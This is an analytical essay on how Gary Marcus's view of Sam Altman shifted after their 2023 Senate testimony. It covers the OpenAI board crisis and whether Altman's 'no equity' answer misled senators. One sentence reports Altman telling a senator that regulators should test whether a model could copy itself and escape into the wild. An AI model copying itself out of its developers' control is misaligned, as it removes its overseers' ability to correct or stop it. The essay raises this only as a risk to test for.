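# Gary Marcus's reassessment of Sam Altman after their May 2023 Senate testimony

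## What did Marcus think of Altman at the 2023 hearing?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's methods and promises. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 they testified side by side before a US Senate subcommittee. Marcus was already warning senators about OpenAI, but he told them that Altman's fears about AI were sincere. By December he was publicly questioning Altman's candour, and in 2024 he wrote that he and the Senate had "probably been played". His two main charges were that Altman had misled the senators about his financial stake in OpenAI, and that OpenAI had worked against the kind of regulation Altman asked Congress for.

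The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held the 2023 hearing. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, called it the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senators from both parties said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Altman and Marcus testified under oath, as did Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

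Altman described OpenAI's unusual structure in his opening statement and presented it to the senators as a sign that OpenAI put its mission first. He and others had founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2023 it also ran a commercial business, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars (Fortune, 2023), but a nonprofit still governed the whole organization.

### A critic at the witness table

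Blumenthal introduced Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had also founded AI companies, as "well known for his challenges to contemporary AI". Those challenges went back more than a decade. In slides for a talk soon after the hearing, Marcus quoted his own 2012 warning in *The New Yorker* about deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots: a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". The same slides recalled that by May 2022 mocking the sceptics had become a meme. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in the spring of 2023, Marcus responded with posts called "GPT-4's Successes, and GPT-4's Failures" and "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?", both of which Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists among his work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system as capable as people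 across most tasks.)

A Microsoft chatbot nicknamed Sydney turned Marcus from technical criticism to policy. Released in February 2023, it advised a *New York Times* columnist to get a divorce. Marcus said that, had he run Microsoft, he would have withdrawn it for a time, as Microsoft had done with its earlier chatbot Tay and Meta with its language model Galactica after problems appeared. Microsoft kept Sydney running, and Marcus told the senators that he then largely stopped writing about technical questions because "I need to work on policy." He also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, though he told Senator Josh Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about limiting mass deployment.

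Marcus criticized OpenAI in his opening statement. He said the big technology companies' plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and asked why anyone should, given the money at stake. He warned that "missions drift" and said humanity had "taken a back seat". OpenAI had set out to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Seven years later, in his account, it was "largely beholden to Microsoft" and caught up in a contest over search engines that had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products.

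Marcus returned to both complaints under questioning. On secrecy, he said outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and that the choice of data could shape users' political opinions: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." When Altman said OpenAI did not rely on advertising, Marcus agreed, then added that the company was now working for Microsoft and that he did not know what Microsoft had in mind. These criticisms concerned the company and the pressures on it, and he made no accusation against Altman himself.

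### Three exchanges with Altman

Blumenthal began the first exchange by reading Altman a sentence Altman had written, which said superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal guessed that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman spoke only about jobs in his answer. He said that GPT-4 was a tool rather than a creature, that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that future jobs would be better.

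After giving his own view of employment, Marcus added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, though he was not sure the rules allowed the remark. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," he said, calling it "germane to find out". Blumenthal passed the question back to Altman. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published the same day on the website Tech Policy Press, gives the reply in full. Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

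Altman's reply was broader than his first answer but still vague. He did not repeat the idea that AI might end human existence, which Blumenthal had just quoted to him. The reporter who interviewed Marcus for TechCrunch that week noticed that Altman had also not mentioned autonomous weapons, which the two had discussed some years earlier as a top concern. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, likewise described Altman as "not explicit" about the hardest risks. That is fair for this exchange but a little strong for the whole session, because Altman later told Senator John Kennedy that regulators should test whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. He also suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that help with creating novel biological agents would be a sensible threshold for requiring a licence. Marcus had noticed that Altman's first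 answer left out something important and said so in front of the senators, but he did not press the point once Altman had replied.

A few weeks before the hearing, Marcus and Anka Reuel had argued in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI. As Marcus later told it, Altman mentioned before the session opened that he supported the idea. Caught off guard, Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, "never expecting that he would".

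Senator Dick Durbin asked how any American agency could deal with AI built elsewhere. Marcus said the diplomacy was above his pay grade, but he made a commercial argument for a global body. He said that training a large model is expensive and uses a lot of energy, so companies would not want to train a separate one for each of 190 countries with its own rules. Altman asked to come in and began, "I want to echo support for what Mr. Marcus said." He said the United States should act first but that something global was needed, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, as a precedent. He added that Washington could use its influence over the supply of specialised chips to get other countries to join.

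Marcus was amazed. He had privately predicted that Altman would keep his support for such an agency to himself, but Altman promptly declared it to the Senate. The declaration committed Altman to little, since no such agency existed and no bill proposed one. He also softened it within the hour. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked about China, Altman said that it did not "necessarily have to be a world organization", provided that some set of controls had global effect.

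The remark about sincerity came near the end, in Blumenthal's second round of questions. Altman had said that most of the session had dealt with present-day risks, and asked that people also spend time on the challenges of more capable systems. Blumenthal said that he and Altman had talked privately. "You know how much I care," Altman said, and Blumenthal agreed. Marcus then added for the record that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had except once, and that Altman's sincerity about "those fears" was "very apparent physically", more so than television could convey.

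By "those fears" Marcus meant fears about future, more powerful AI, so his remark, taken literally, means only that Altman seemed sincere about them. He went further a few minutes later, in a reply to Senator Cory Booker about corporate power. He said he had learned from Sydney that even a nonprofit such as OpenAI could be bought by others who would use it as they pleased. In this warning about who might control OpenAI after Altman, he added in passing that "Sam's values, I think, have become clear today". This compliment was the most generous thing Marcus said about Altman all day, because it covered his character as well as his fears. Altman had already told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus did not comment on that answer.

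### What Marcus put in writing in June

Marcus returned to the question about three weeks later in *Two models of AI oversight*, an essay for his newsletter that *Communications of the ACM* republished as *Controlling AI* (2023). He wrote that asking "Is Sam Altman sincere" when he calls for regulation had become "a popular sport". Many people doubted that he was. Marcus, who had sat three feet from Altman and watched his body language, thought he was "at least in part sincere". He believed that Altman was truly worried about risks ranging from misinformation to serious physical harm to humanity, and that the request was not just a ploy to protect established companies from small competitors.

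At the hearing, Marcus had spoken about Altman's fears. Now he was also speaking about Altman's motives for wanting regulation, which is a larger claim. He was more guarded too, saying "at least in part" where he had earlier said "very apparent".

Marcus then said that "it doesn't matter whether Sam is sincere or not", because Altman was one actor among several. Marcus had heard a rumour that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's models and could use them as it pleased. If so, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could race ahead if he wanted to, even if Altman was worried. Marcus thought the rules that governments wrote mattered instead. His great worry was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. He described it as governments "making rules that entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity". He had also raised this at the hearing,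 when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Marcus agreed with everything Altman had just said on the point, then added the danger of a system that merely looked like regulation and kept small companies out.

The essay asked governments to require approval before AI was deployed at large scale and independent audits afterwards, and it called for strong liability laws. Marcus and Altman therefore agreed on much of the policy. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers of 13 June, Marcus (2023) also favoured a national AI agency and the licensing of AI systems, and said he agreed with "Mr Altman that we need a new liability framework". The Decoder's report on the hearing, *An unlikely alliance*, had already described this agreement. Marcus's written answers also made demands that were much less comfortable for OpenAI, including that companies disclose far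 more about their training data and use copyrighted work only when its owners opt in.

By the middle of June 2023, Marcus had publicly said that Altman's fears were real, that his appeal for regulation was at least partly honest, and that his values were clear. He had also backed several of the same policies as Altman. He had never vouched for OpenAI as an institution, and he had told the Senate under oath that its mission had drifted. He had not promised that Altman or OpenAI would keep supporting regulation once a real bill was under consideration, and he had said nothing about Altman's finances. In both the testimony and the essay, he described the threat to OpenAI's good intentions as coming from Microsoft or some future owner, and he did not raise the possibility that it might come from Altman.

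### How much could demeanour show?

Marcus based his judgement partly on how Altman looked and sounded from the next chair, which is weak evidence for most of what people wanted to know. At best, a person's bearing shows that he feels something. A chief executive can be frightened of a technology and still prefer rules that suit his company, and his posture would not reveal that preference. Marcus also had little to compare with, having sat that close to Altman only once before, and any witness at a Senate hearing tries to look earnest. The exchange about the international agency was better evidence because Altman's private and public words matched. Neither kind of evidence could show what he would do later, when supporting regulation might hurt OpenAI.

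Two senators shared Marcus's favourable view of Altman. Blumenthal closed the hearing by saying that he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part, and Booker called Altman's values compelling. Both mentioned earlier private conversations with him. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. In remarks quoted in the institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, she took the hearing's friendly tone as a sign of how well intimate events, such as a private dinner Altman had held, had worked on lawmakers.

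Other observers looked at what Altman stood to gain. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described his request as "a smart maneuver" because a company that expects regulation may as well welcome it and help shape it. The Verge reported that West and the heads of two smaller AI companies feared industry capture. Will Oremus of *The Washington Post*, speaking in On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, told listeners to "be wary of the hero narrative" in which the man building the leading systems is also the man who will save people from them. He listed rules that Altman had not invited, including limits on training with copyrighted work and mandatory disclosure of training data. Marcus had pressed for disclosure, and Oremus thought Altman had sidestepped the issue. Oremus also said that Altman did not think AI companies should be liable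 when their models steer someone wrong. The transcript does not support that claim. Altman told Durbin that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" and told Graham that this responsibility should be clear, though he did not commit to a particular liability rule.

Three days after the hearing, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson raised the sharpest doubts about Altman himself. In *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?*, Olson (2023) called his performance "a master class in wooing policymakers" and described him as a man "whose actions speak louder than his words". Her main evidence, which Marcus had also presented to the Senate, was OpenAI's change from a nonprofit free of financial obligations to a commercial partner of Microsoft. Marcus had attributed the change to outside pressure on the company, but Olson attributed it to a series of choices by Altman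 and inferred that he might also drop his support for any regulation that got in the way of building superhuman AI. When they spoke by telephone a few hours after the hearing, Marcus was hopeful that the country would have a national AI agency within twelve months. Olson expected Congress to pass nothing serious, in which case Altman could safely tell the senators whatever they wanted to hear.

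## When did Marcus change his mind, and what part did the board crisis play?

Marcus's published view of Altman changed in the three weeks after 17 November 2023, the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Since the hearing, Marcus had mostly criticized OpenAI's technology and valuation. *Sitemap* (Marcus, 2023), an index of his newsletter for that year, lists titles such as "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?" and "Top 5 reasons OpenAI is probably not worth 90 billion dollars". No title before 16 November includes Altman's name. The index is incomplete (it lacks an important post from December), so it doesn't rule out earlier doubts. But Marcus often wrote pointed headlines, and he would probably have used one if he had decided over the summer that Altman had misled the Senate.

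Marcus's post of 16 November, *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, was friendly and teasing. In March 2022 Marcus had suggested in the magazine *Nautilus* that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and Altman had mocked him on Twitter as a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Now Altman had told an audience in Cambridge that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, could advance the field only so far. Marcus called this "the sweetest vindication of all" and added, "I couldn't have said it better." He treated Altman as having come to the right view and did not suggest bad faith.

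### Five days in November

The next afternoon, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, apparently over a video call, according to Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. The board said in a statement that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The board gave no example. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position on the board and quit the company the same day.

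Without an example, people came up with their own explanations. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI "that benefits all of humanity". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that some employees took this to mean Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then ruled out many possible causes and blamed poor communication.

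The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little other power. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI and had so far delivered only part of it. The company announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research unit there, as CJR recounted, while OpenAI's employees circulated a letter of protest. More than 95 per cent of the employees demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and many threatened to leave. OpenAI took him back on 22 November. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept a seat. Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back.

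Marcus wrote almost daily during the crisis and at first criticized the board. On 18 November, in *Firing Sam and then trying to bring him back is a hot mess*, he pointed out that the directors had publicly doubted Altman's "veracity" and were already reportedly trying to get him back. He called them "fickle, regardless of outcome".

By the following day Marcus was more worried about the people trying to overrule the board. He wrote in a post that he felt "sick to his stomach", as Mollman (2023) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus*. He pointed out that the directors had no money at stake and that their job was to "look out for humanity", yet the employees and investors of the business they oversaw were about to undo their decision. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," he concluded. He thought this might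 endanger OpenAI's mission "if there was any substance at all to the Board's concerns". On the third day of the crisis, he was defending the board's authority but had not made up his mind about its reasons.

Marcus showed the first clear signs of distrust in an interview six months after he had vouched to the Senate for the sincerity of Altman's fears about AI. Angus Colwell interviewed him for *The Spectator*'s *‘I was astounded’* on the night before Altman's return to OpenAI. In the version that *The Spectator Australia* ran as *‘OpenAI is likely to fail now’* (2023), Marcus suggested that the directors had learned something about one of Altman's other companies that conflicted with OpenAI's mission and that Altman had not properly disclosed. He said he was speculating and could be wrong. When Colwell asked whether he believed Altman's claim that safety was his priority, Marcus replied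 that Altman's expected move to Microsoft "suggests otherwise" and that such choices "say something about what his actual values might be".

Marcus also reconsidered Altman's Cambridge remarks, which had pleased him so much on 16 November, less than a week earlier. He said Altman had perhaps been "playing some kind of game there", which would suggest he was "duplicitous". The alternative was that OpenAI had no breakthrough that looked like AGI.

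Marcus had not made up his mind. After OpenAI rehired Altman, he emailed Colwell that there was "a lot to like about how it turned out". In another post from late November, he blamed OpenAI's structure. He wrote that combining a nonprofit with a business had always been "a ticking time bomb", because the people trying to make money would never get on perfectly with those charged with keeping the world safe. By that explanation, the crisis could have happened even if everyone had been honest.

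### "Not consistently candid"

In early December Marcus used the board's phrase as the title of a post and, for the first time, argued at length that the directors had probably meant what they said. He began with three rival theories that had been popular on X. The first was that D'Angelo had acted out of a conflict of interest, since Quora had its own chatbot. In the second, as Marcus summarized it, the technology journalist Kara Swisher saw a palace coup by a disastrous board over a mere difference of opinion. The third, in his paraphrase, was the investor and writer Mike Solana's claim that the director Helen Toner was a communist.

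Marcus was unfair to at least one of them. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* quotes Swisher's early reporting, in which one source on Altman's side called the dismissal a coup and another person said it was the right move. Her sources also described a real dispute between the profit-seeking and safety-minded sides of OpenAI. But Marcus did not exaggerate the widespread hostility towards the directors. RealClearBooks' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (2023), for instance, called the directors "decel cult members", meaning people who want to slow AI down.

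Marcus admitted that "for a little while" Swisher's case against the board "had me going". A report on Sunday 19 November made him hesitate. It said the talks had stalled because Altman wanted a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. Marcus allowed that this might be standard procedure, but it caught his attention. He then came to a fourth theory, which he jokingly called "really dopey", that the directors were worried about Altman's candour, as they had said. At first the main support for this theory was a post by Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who accused Altman of lying to him. Marcus had initially taken the post for something like hearsay. As far as he knew, every new fact since 20 November had favoured the board.

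Several of those facts came from the settlement. D'Angelo had stayed on the board, and Altman had publicly rejected the theory about D'Angelo's motives. Altman had also given up his own board seat, accepted that Brockman would lose his, and agreed to an internal investigation. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded so much "if there was really nothing that even looked like legitimate beef".

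This is the weakest part of the argument. The outgoing directors still controlled the seats, so Altman needed their agreement to return quickly, and his company was at risk of falling apart in the meantime. An innocent chief executive might well have accepted the same terms and might even have welcomed an investigation. Marcus conceded in the post that Altman could be innocent. D'Angelo kept his seat, which does count against the idea that he had acted corruptly, particularly as Altman defended him, but it is much weaker evidence that he had been right about Altman. The concessions show that the directors had bargaining power, which they would have had whether or not their complaint was justified.

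Marcus had better evidence in an article that Charles Duhigg had just published in *The New Yorker*. Duhigg reported that Altman had approached directors separately about removing Toner, and that some of them, after comparing what he had told them, felt he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side told Duhigg that Altman had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. Duhigg's account described a specific dispute about candour and matched the directors' original statement.

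Other material from November helps explain why Toner's seat mattered. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed to a *New York Times* report that the directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed members. He also quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make it permanent. Gwern inferred this plan from the vote count, so the motive is plausible but unproven. It does explain how a dispute over one director could have looked to the others like a threat to the board's only real power.

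The last new fact in Marcus's post was that Altman had an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investment firm Altman once ran. *Wired* had reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy chips from a company in which Altman had a stake. The report reminded Marcus of Altman's Senate answer about equity, and he found the Y Combinator stake "after poking around." Marcus had no evidence that this stake had played any part in the directors' decision, but he could now compare the board's general complaint with something he had heard Altman say under oath while sitting next to him.

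### The Guardian essay's version

Marcus later gave a different account in an August 2024 essay for *The Guardian*, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people on Earth* (Marcus, 2024), concluding that he and the Senate had probably been played. He wrote that a tip about Altman's equity had started his doubts, and that Altman's dismissal had not much surprised him. Those two statements suggest that he had begun to distrust Altman before 17 November.

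Marcus's published statements from 2023 suggest otherwise. On the eve of Altman's dismissal in November, Marcus was congratulating him. After the dismissal, he told Colwell that he was "astounded" because Altman was "one of the most popular CEOs of all time". In December he traced his interest in the equity to the chip report, which appeared after the crisis was over.

The accounts can be partly reconciled. Somebody may have given Marcus the tip while he was investigating in December, or he may have received it earlier and thought little of it until the chip report. His answer to Colwell also included "but I could see how it happened at the same time", which is fairly close to what he wrote in *The Guardian*. But it is hard to be both astounded and not much surprised by the same event. Where the accounts conflict, the ones from 2023 deserve more weight, since Marcus gave them within days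 and before he had a settled story. Ordinary hindsight is enough to explain the difference. Once he had concluded that Altman was not candid, a dismissal for lack of candour would seem less surprising in memory.

Based on the evidence from 2023, the board crisis came before Marcus's discovery about Altman's equity. The crisis gave Marcus a reason to re-examine Altman's words, and Altman's answer about equity was the first thing Marcus found that he could check himself.

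### The case Marcus made in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Marcus widened his complaint from one omission to the way Altman persuades people in general. *The Sam Altman Playbook* described a mix of charm, "soft-spoken personal humility and absolute confidence in outlandish claims". Altman seemed so nice, Marcus wrote, that "pushback somehow seems like bad form". He also described a kind of inoculation, in which Altman briefly acknowledges that critics exist but never says what they object to.

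In the essay, Marcus did not discuss the dismissal or withdraw what he had told the Senate about Altman's fears. He quoted Altman's answer to the senators about his worst fears to show that Altman knew AI had dangers, but charged that Altman "often temporarily suppresses his own concerns in order to sell a story". So a year after the hearing, Marcus still seems to have thought the fears were real, but he no longer believed that Altman would speak up about them when it was inconvenient.

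Later that spring, in *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?*, Marcus listed several of OpenAI's failings. They included severance terms that discouraged former employees from criticising the company and, according to one report, a failure to provide resources it had promised for safety. He wrote that Altman "appears to have misled people (including US Senators)" about his holdings. He now sided openly with the former directors, two of whom had just written about OpenAI's governance in *The Economist*. "They tried to warn us before, and few people listened," he wrote. One of his lessons was about the halo effect, the tendency to think well of a person in general because of one attractive quality. He applied it to the government and the media, but it also describes his own judgement at the hearing fairly well. He ended the post by saying he had "been trying to warn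 people about OpenAI since 2019", which is fair as a description of his attitude to the company, though he had not distrusted Altman for that long.

Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in September 2024. *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), a chapter excerpted in *Fortune*, describes Altman as one of several technology leaders who hype their products and leave things out. On Altman's Senate answer, Marcus granted that he "probably does mostly work for the love of the job", and for the power that goes with it, rather than for money, but complained that by omitting his indirect interests Altman "passed himself off as more noble than he really is".

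In the book, Marcus also discounted the staff petition as evidence of support for Altman. Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. *Business Insider* had reported that although staff signed the letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, "no one really wanted to do it". Marcus inferred that they wanted the sale more than they wanted Altman. The sale did give employees a reason to sign, but he could not know how many signed for that reason, and loyalty to Altman or fear for the company would also have led people to sign. Marcus was less careful elsewhere in the chapter, where he cited Altman's Reddit comment that "AGI has been achieved internally" as an example of hype without mentioning that Altman had edited it to say he was joking.

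Hendrix (2024) asked Marcus about the industry's moral character in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, an interview about the book. Marcus said his generally positive view of technology had changed most sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when companies saw how much money they might make. His disillusion with the industry therefore predated the hearing, and for a time he had made something of an exception for Altman. He also said OpenAI's new directors were "retrenching around Altman" and neglecting the public interest.

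### Later evidence about the directors' reasons

Toner gave her own account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. As examples, she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after a paper she had written annoyed him. Her account was much more specific than the November 2023 statement, though she had been on the losing side of the dispute.

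OpenAI based its reply on the investigation that Altman had agreed to, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had concluded that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman returned to the board and said that he should have handled his disagreement with a former director with more grace and care. When Toner's interview came out, Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, pointed to these findings and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter.

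WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust is close to what the directors had claimed, but the firm sided with Altman on whether he deserved to lose his job. The finding fits Marcus's "dopey" theory better than any of the other theories he listed, and it doesn't support his earlier guess about an undisclosed conflict with one of Altman's other companies. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the complaints.

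More evidence from inside the company has emerged since. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had brought questions about Altman's management to the board. Murati replied that she had only answered directors who approached her, and had told them nothing she had not already told Altman. Sutskever had written the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, he testified that much of the material had come from Murati, and that he had believed her without checking all of it with the other people involved. The memo is therefore good evidence of what the directors were told in 2023, but weaker evidence that each story in it was true.

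In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* summarised its main findings. One of Sutskever's memos reportedly opened with the word "Lying", and in the memos he questioned whether the board was getting an accurate picture of the company, including its safety work. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, had recorded similar concerns in private notes over several years. He wrote the notes while he worked at OpenAI, so they are harder to put down to his current rivalry with Altman. Other colleagues defended Altman as highly effective and credited him with much of OpenAI's growth. Tom's Guide found no single "smoking gun" in the reporting.

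By this point several insiders had made similar complaints about Altman's candour, some of them before the dismissal, so the directors probably did not invent theirs to cover some other motive. People still dispute whether Altman deceived the board or merely managed it badly, and his defenders can fairly say that the one formal review concluded he did not have to go.

In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the investigation made the case against trusting Altman "significantly more strongly" than he had, and that it vindicated concerns "first raised here", in his newsletter. This overstates his priority, since Olson had questioned Altman's reliability while Marcus was still vouching for him, and the directors had made their accusation before Marcus made his. Marcus also asked whether Altman's decisions needed outside review, and whether anyone would want Altman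 alone to decide on the release of a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus had already called for outside control of AI companies in June 2023, but at that time he thought it did not matter whether Altman was sincere.

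## Was Altman's statement that he had no equity misleading?

Altman was answering a question about his income when he told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. He had proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said. Kennedy then asked, "You make a lot of money. Do you?" In Hendrix's transcript, Altman began "I make no…" and then said, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy found that interesting and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman replied, "I'm doing this cuz I love it."

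Like the other witnesses, Altman had sworn that morning to tell "the whole truth". Kennedy asked only about his income, but Altman brought up ownership and motive himself, and his answers together suggested that he would not get richer if OpenAI did well.

Critics have made three different accusations about this answer. The first is that it was false because Altman did own equity. The second is that it was true but misleading, because he left out an interest that would have changed what the senators concluded. The third is that he left it out deliberately to deceive them. The third requires evidence of what Altman intended as well as what he owned.

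### What Altman owned

The claim that Altman's statement was false is weak. In December 2023, Marcus called the statement "only half the truth" but did not call it false, and he wrote that, to his knowledge, Altman held no direct equity. Two and a half years later, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) still listed Altman as holding "no disclosed equity". Altman's remark about his pay was also roughly right. OpenAI paid him $73,546 in 2022 and later raised his salary to $76,001, according to Fortune (2025).

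Altman's indirect stake came from his years at Y Combinator. He was a limited partner in one of its funds, meaning that he had invested money and would share in the profits but did not choose the investments. The fund owned part of OpenAI, so Altman's share of the fund would gain value if OpenAI did. Marcus had described the arrangement a little differently, writing that Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator itself. He reasoned that Altman must have known about the OpenAI investment because he had run both organisations. Blumenthal had mentioned Altman's time as president of Y Combinator when he introduced him to the subcommittee, but Altman did not tell the senators that it gave him an interest in OpenAI.

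Altman's stake was public five weeks after the hearing, if not earlier. On 22 June 2023, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that the only thing Altman stood to gain was an "immaterial" fraction of his initial investment through Y Combinator. By December OpenAI was calling it a "small investment", and Marcus quoted that phrase in a footnote while asking the company to publish the value.

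In his later *Guardian* essay, Marcus accused Altman of passing up the chance to correct the record when the subject came up again, citing Robison's article as an example of Altman doubling down. The article only partly supports him. On stage that day, Altman repeated that he had no equity and joked about taking a single share "so I never have to answer this question again". But the article also reported the Y Combinator interest. A magazine article doesn't replace a correction sent to the senators, but it does make it less likely that Altman had a lasting plan to hide the stake.

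Altman's later disclosure about a different fund is more awkward for him. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in an interview that he had also held some OpenAI equity through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and had since sold it. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* pointed out that the public had known about the Y Combinator investment but not this one. *Fortune* later conflated the two, describing a "quite insignificant" stake through a Sequoia-backed fund associated with Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokesperson put the stake at less than a fraction of a percent. If Altman still held the Sequoia interest in May 2023, he left two interests out of his Senate answer, and Robison's readers heard about only one.

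### How much was the stake worth?

In December 2023, Marcus guessed that the Y Combinator stake was worth at least "many tens of millions" of dollars at OpenAI's new valuation of $86 billion. In *The Guardian*, he supposed that Altman indirectly held 0.1 per cent of the company and put the value of that share at nearly $100 million. His arithmetic was about right, since 0.1 per cent of $86 billion is $86 million, but he had no source for the percentage.

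In May 2026 John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, reported that an unnamed person who knew several OpenAI investors had told him Y Combinator's entire stake in OpenAI was about 0.6 per cent. That was worth roughly $5.1 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber was asking whether Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, had a financial reason to speak well of Altman, and his source did not say how much of the stake was Altman's.

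Nobody can calculate Altman's stake from Gruber's number without knowing that portion. The table shows how much the result depends on it, using hypothetical shares in the first column. The 2023 values use the $27 billion valuation Robison reported in June, the closest available to the date of the hearing.

| Hypothetical share of Y Combinator's holding belonging to Altman | Resulting share of OpenAI | Value at $27 billion (2023) | Value at $852 billion (2026) |
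|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006% | $1.6 million | $51 million |
| 5% | 0.03% | $8.1 million | $256 million |
| 16.7% | 0.1% | $27 million | $852 million |

The bottom row shows the 0.1 per cent stake that Marcus assumed. For that to be right, Altman would have had to hold about a sixth of Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI. That is a lot for one passive investor, though not impossible for a former president of the firm. Even then, his stake would have been worth about $27 million at the time of the hearing, less than a third of the amount Marcus gave. The values in the 2023 column are probably somewhat low, because OpenAI has since issued shares to new investors and Y Combinator may have owned a larger percentage then.

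Whether such sums are "immaterial" depends on the comparison. In the top row, Altman's interest in 2023 would have been tiny for a wealthy technology investor, but about 22 times the salary he had just described to Kennedy as enough for health insurance.

### Omission or deception?

Altman defended his answer under oath in May 2026, during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lead lawyer, said Altman had not told the Senate about his interest through the Y Combinator fund. According to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch story, Altman conceded this but argued that people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

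Altman's defence has some merit. People who say they have equity in a company usually mean shares they own directly, and someone with money in many funds may indirectly own small parts of hundreds of businesses without thinking about any one of them. Direct equity also had a particular meaning at OpenAI because, as Robison explained, Altman had originally gone without a stake so that most of the nonprofit's directors would be independent of the business. Kennedy was also making small talk about pay at the end of his questioning time, and he did not ask for a list of investments.

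But understanding how venture funds work would not have helped Kennedy, because Altman had not told him that a fund was involved. Altman was also more than a passive investor. He ran OpenAI, had run Y Combinator, and was asking Congress to write rules for his own industry. He could have briefly added "apart from a small interest through a fund" to his answer. His statement was therefore misleading by omission, although the interest he left out may have been small.

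The evidence for deliberate deception is weaker. Altman raised the subject of equity when he could have stopped at his salary, and he had time to consider the wording because he had given much the same answer to *The New York Times* in March. These facts are equally consistent with a calculated half-truth and with a stock reply he had stopped examining. The interest he left out was also in print within weeks. Proving intent would require something like a message or a witness showing that Altman had thought about mentioning the fund and decided against it, and neither Marcus nor Molo produced one.

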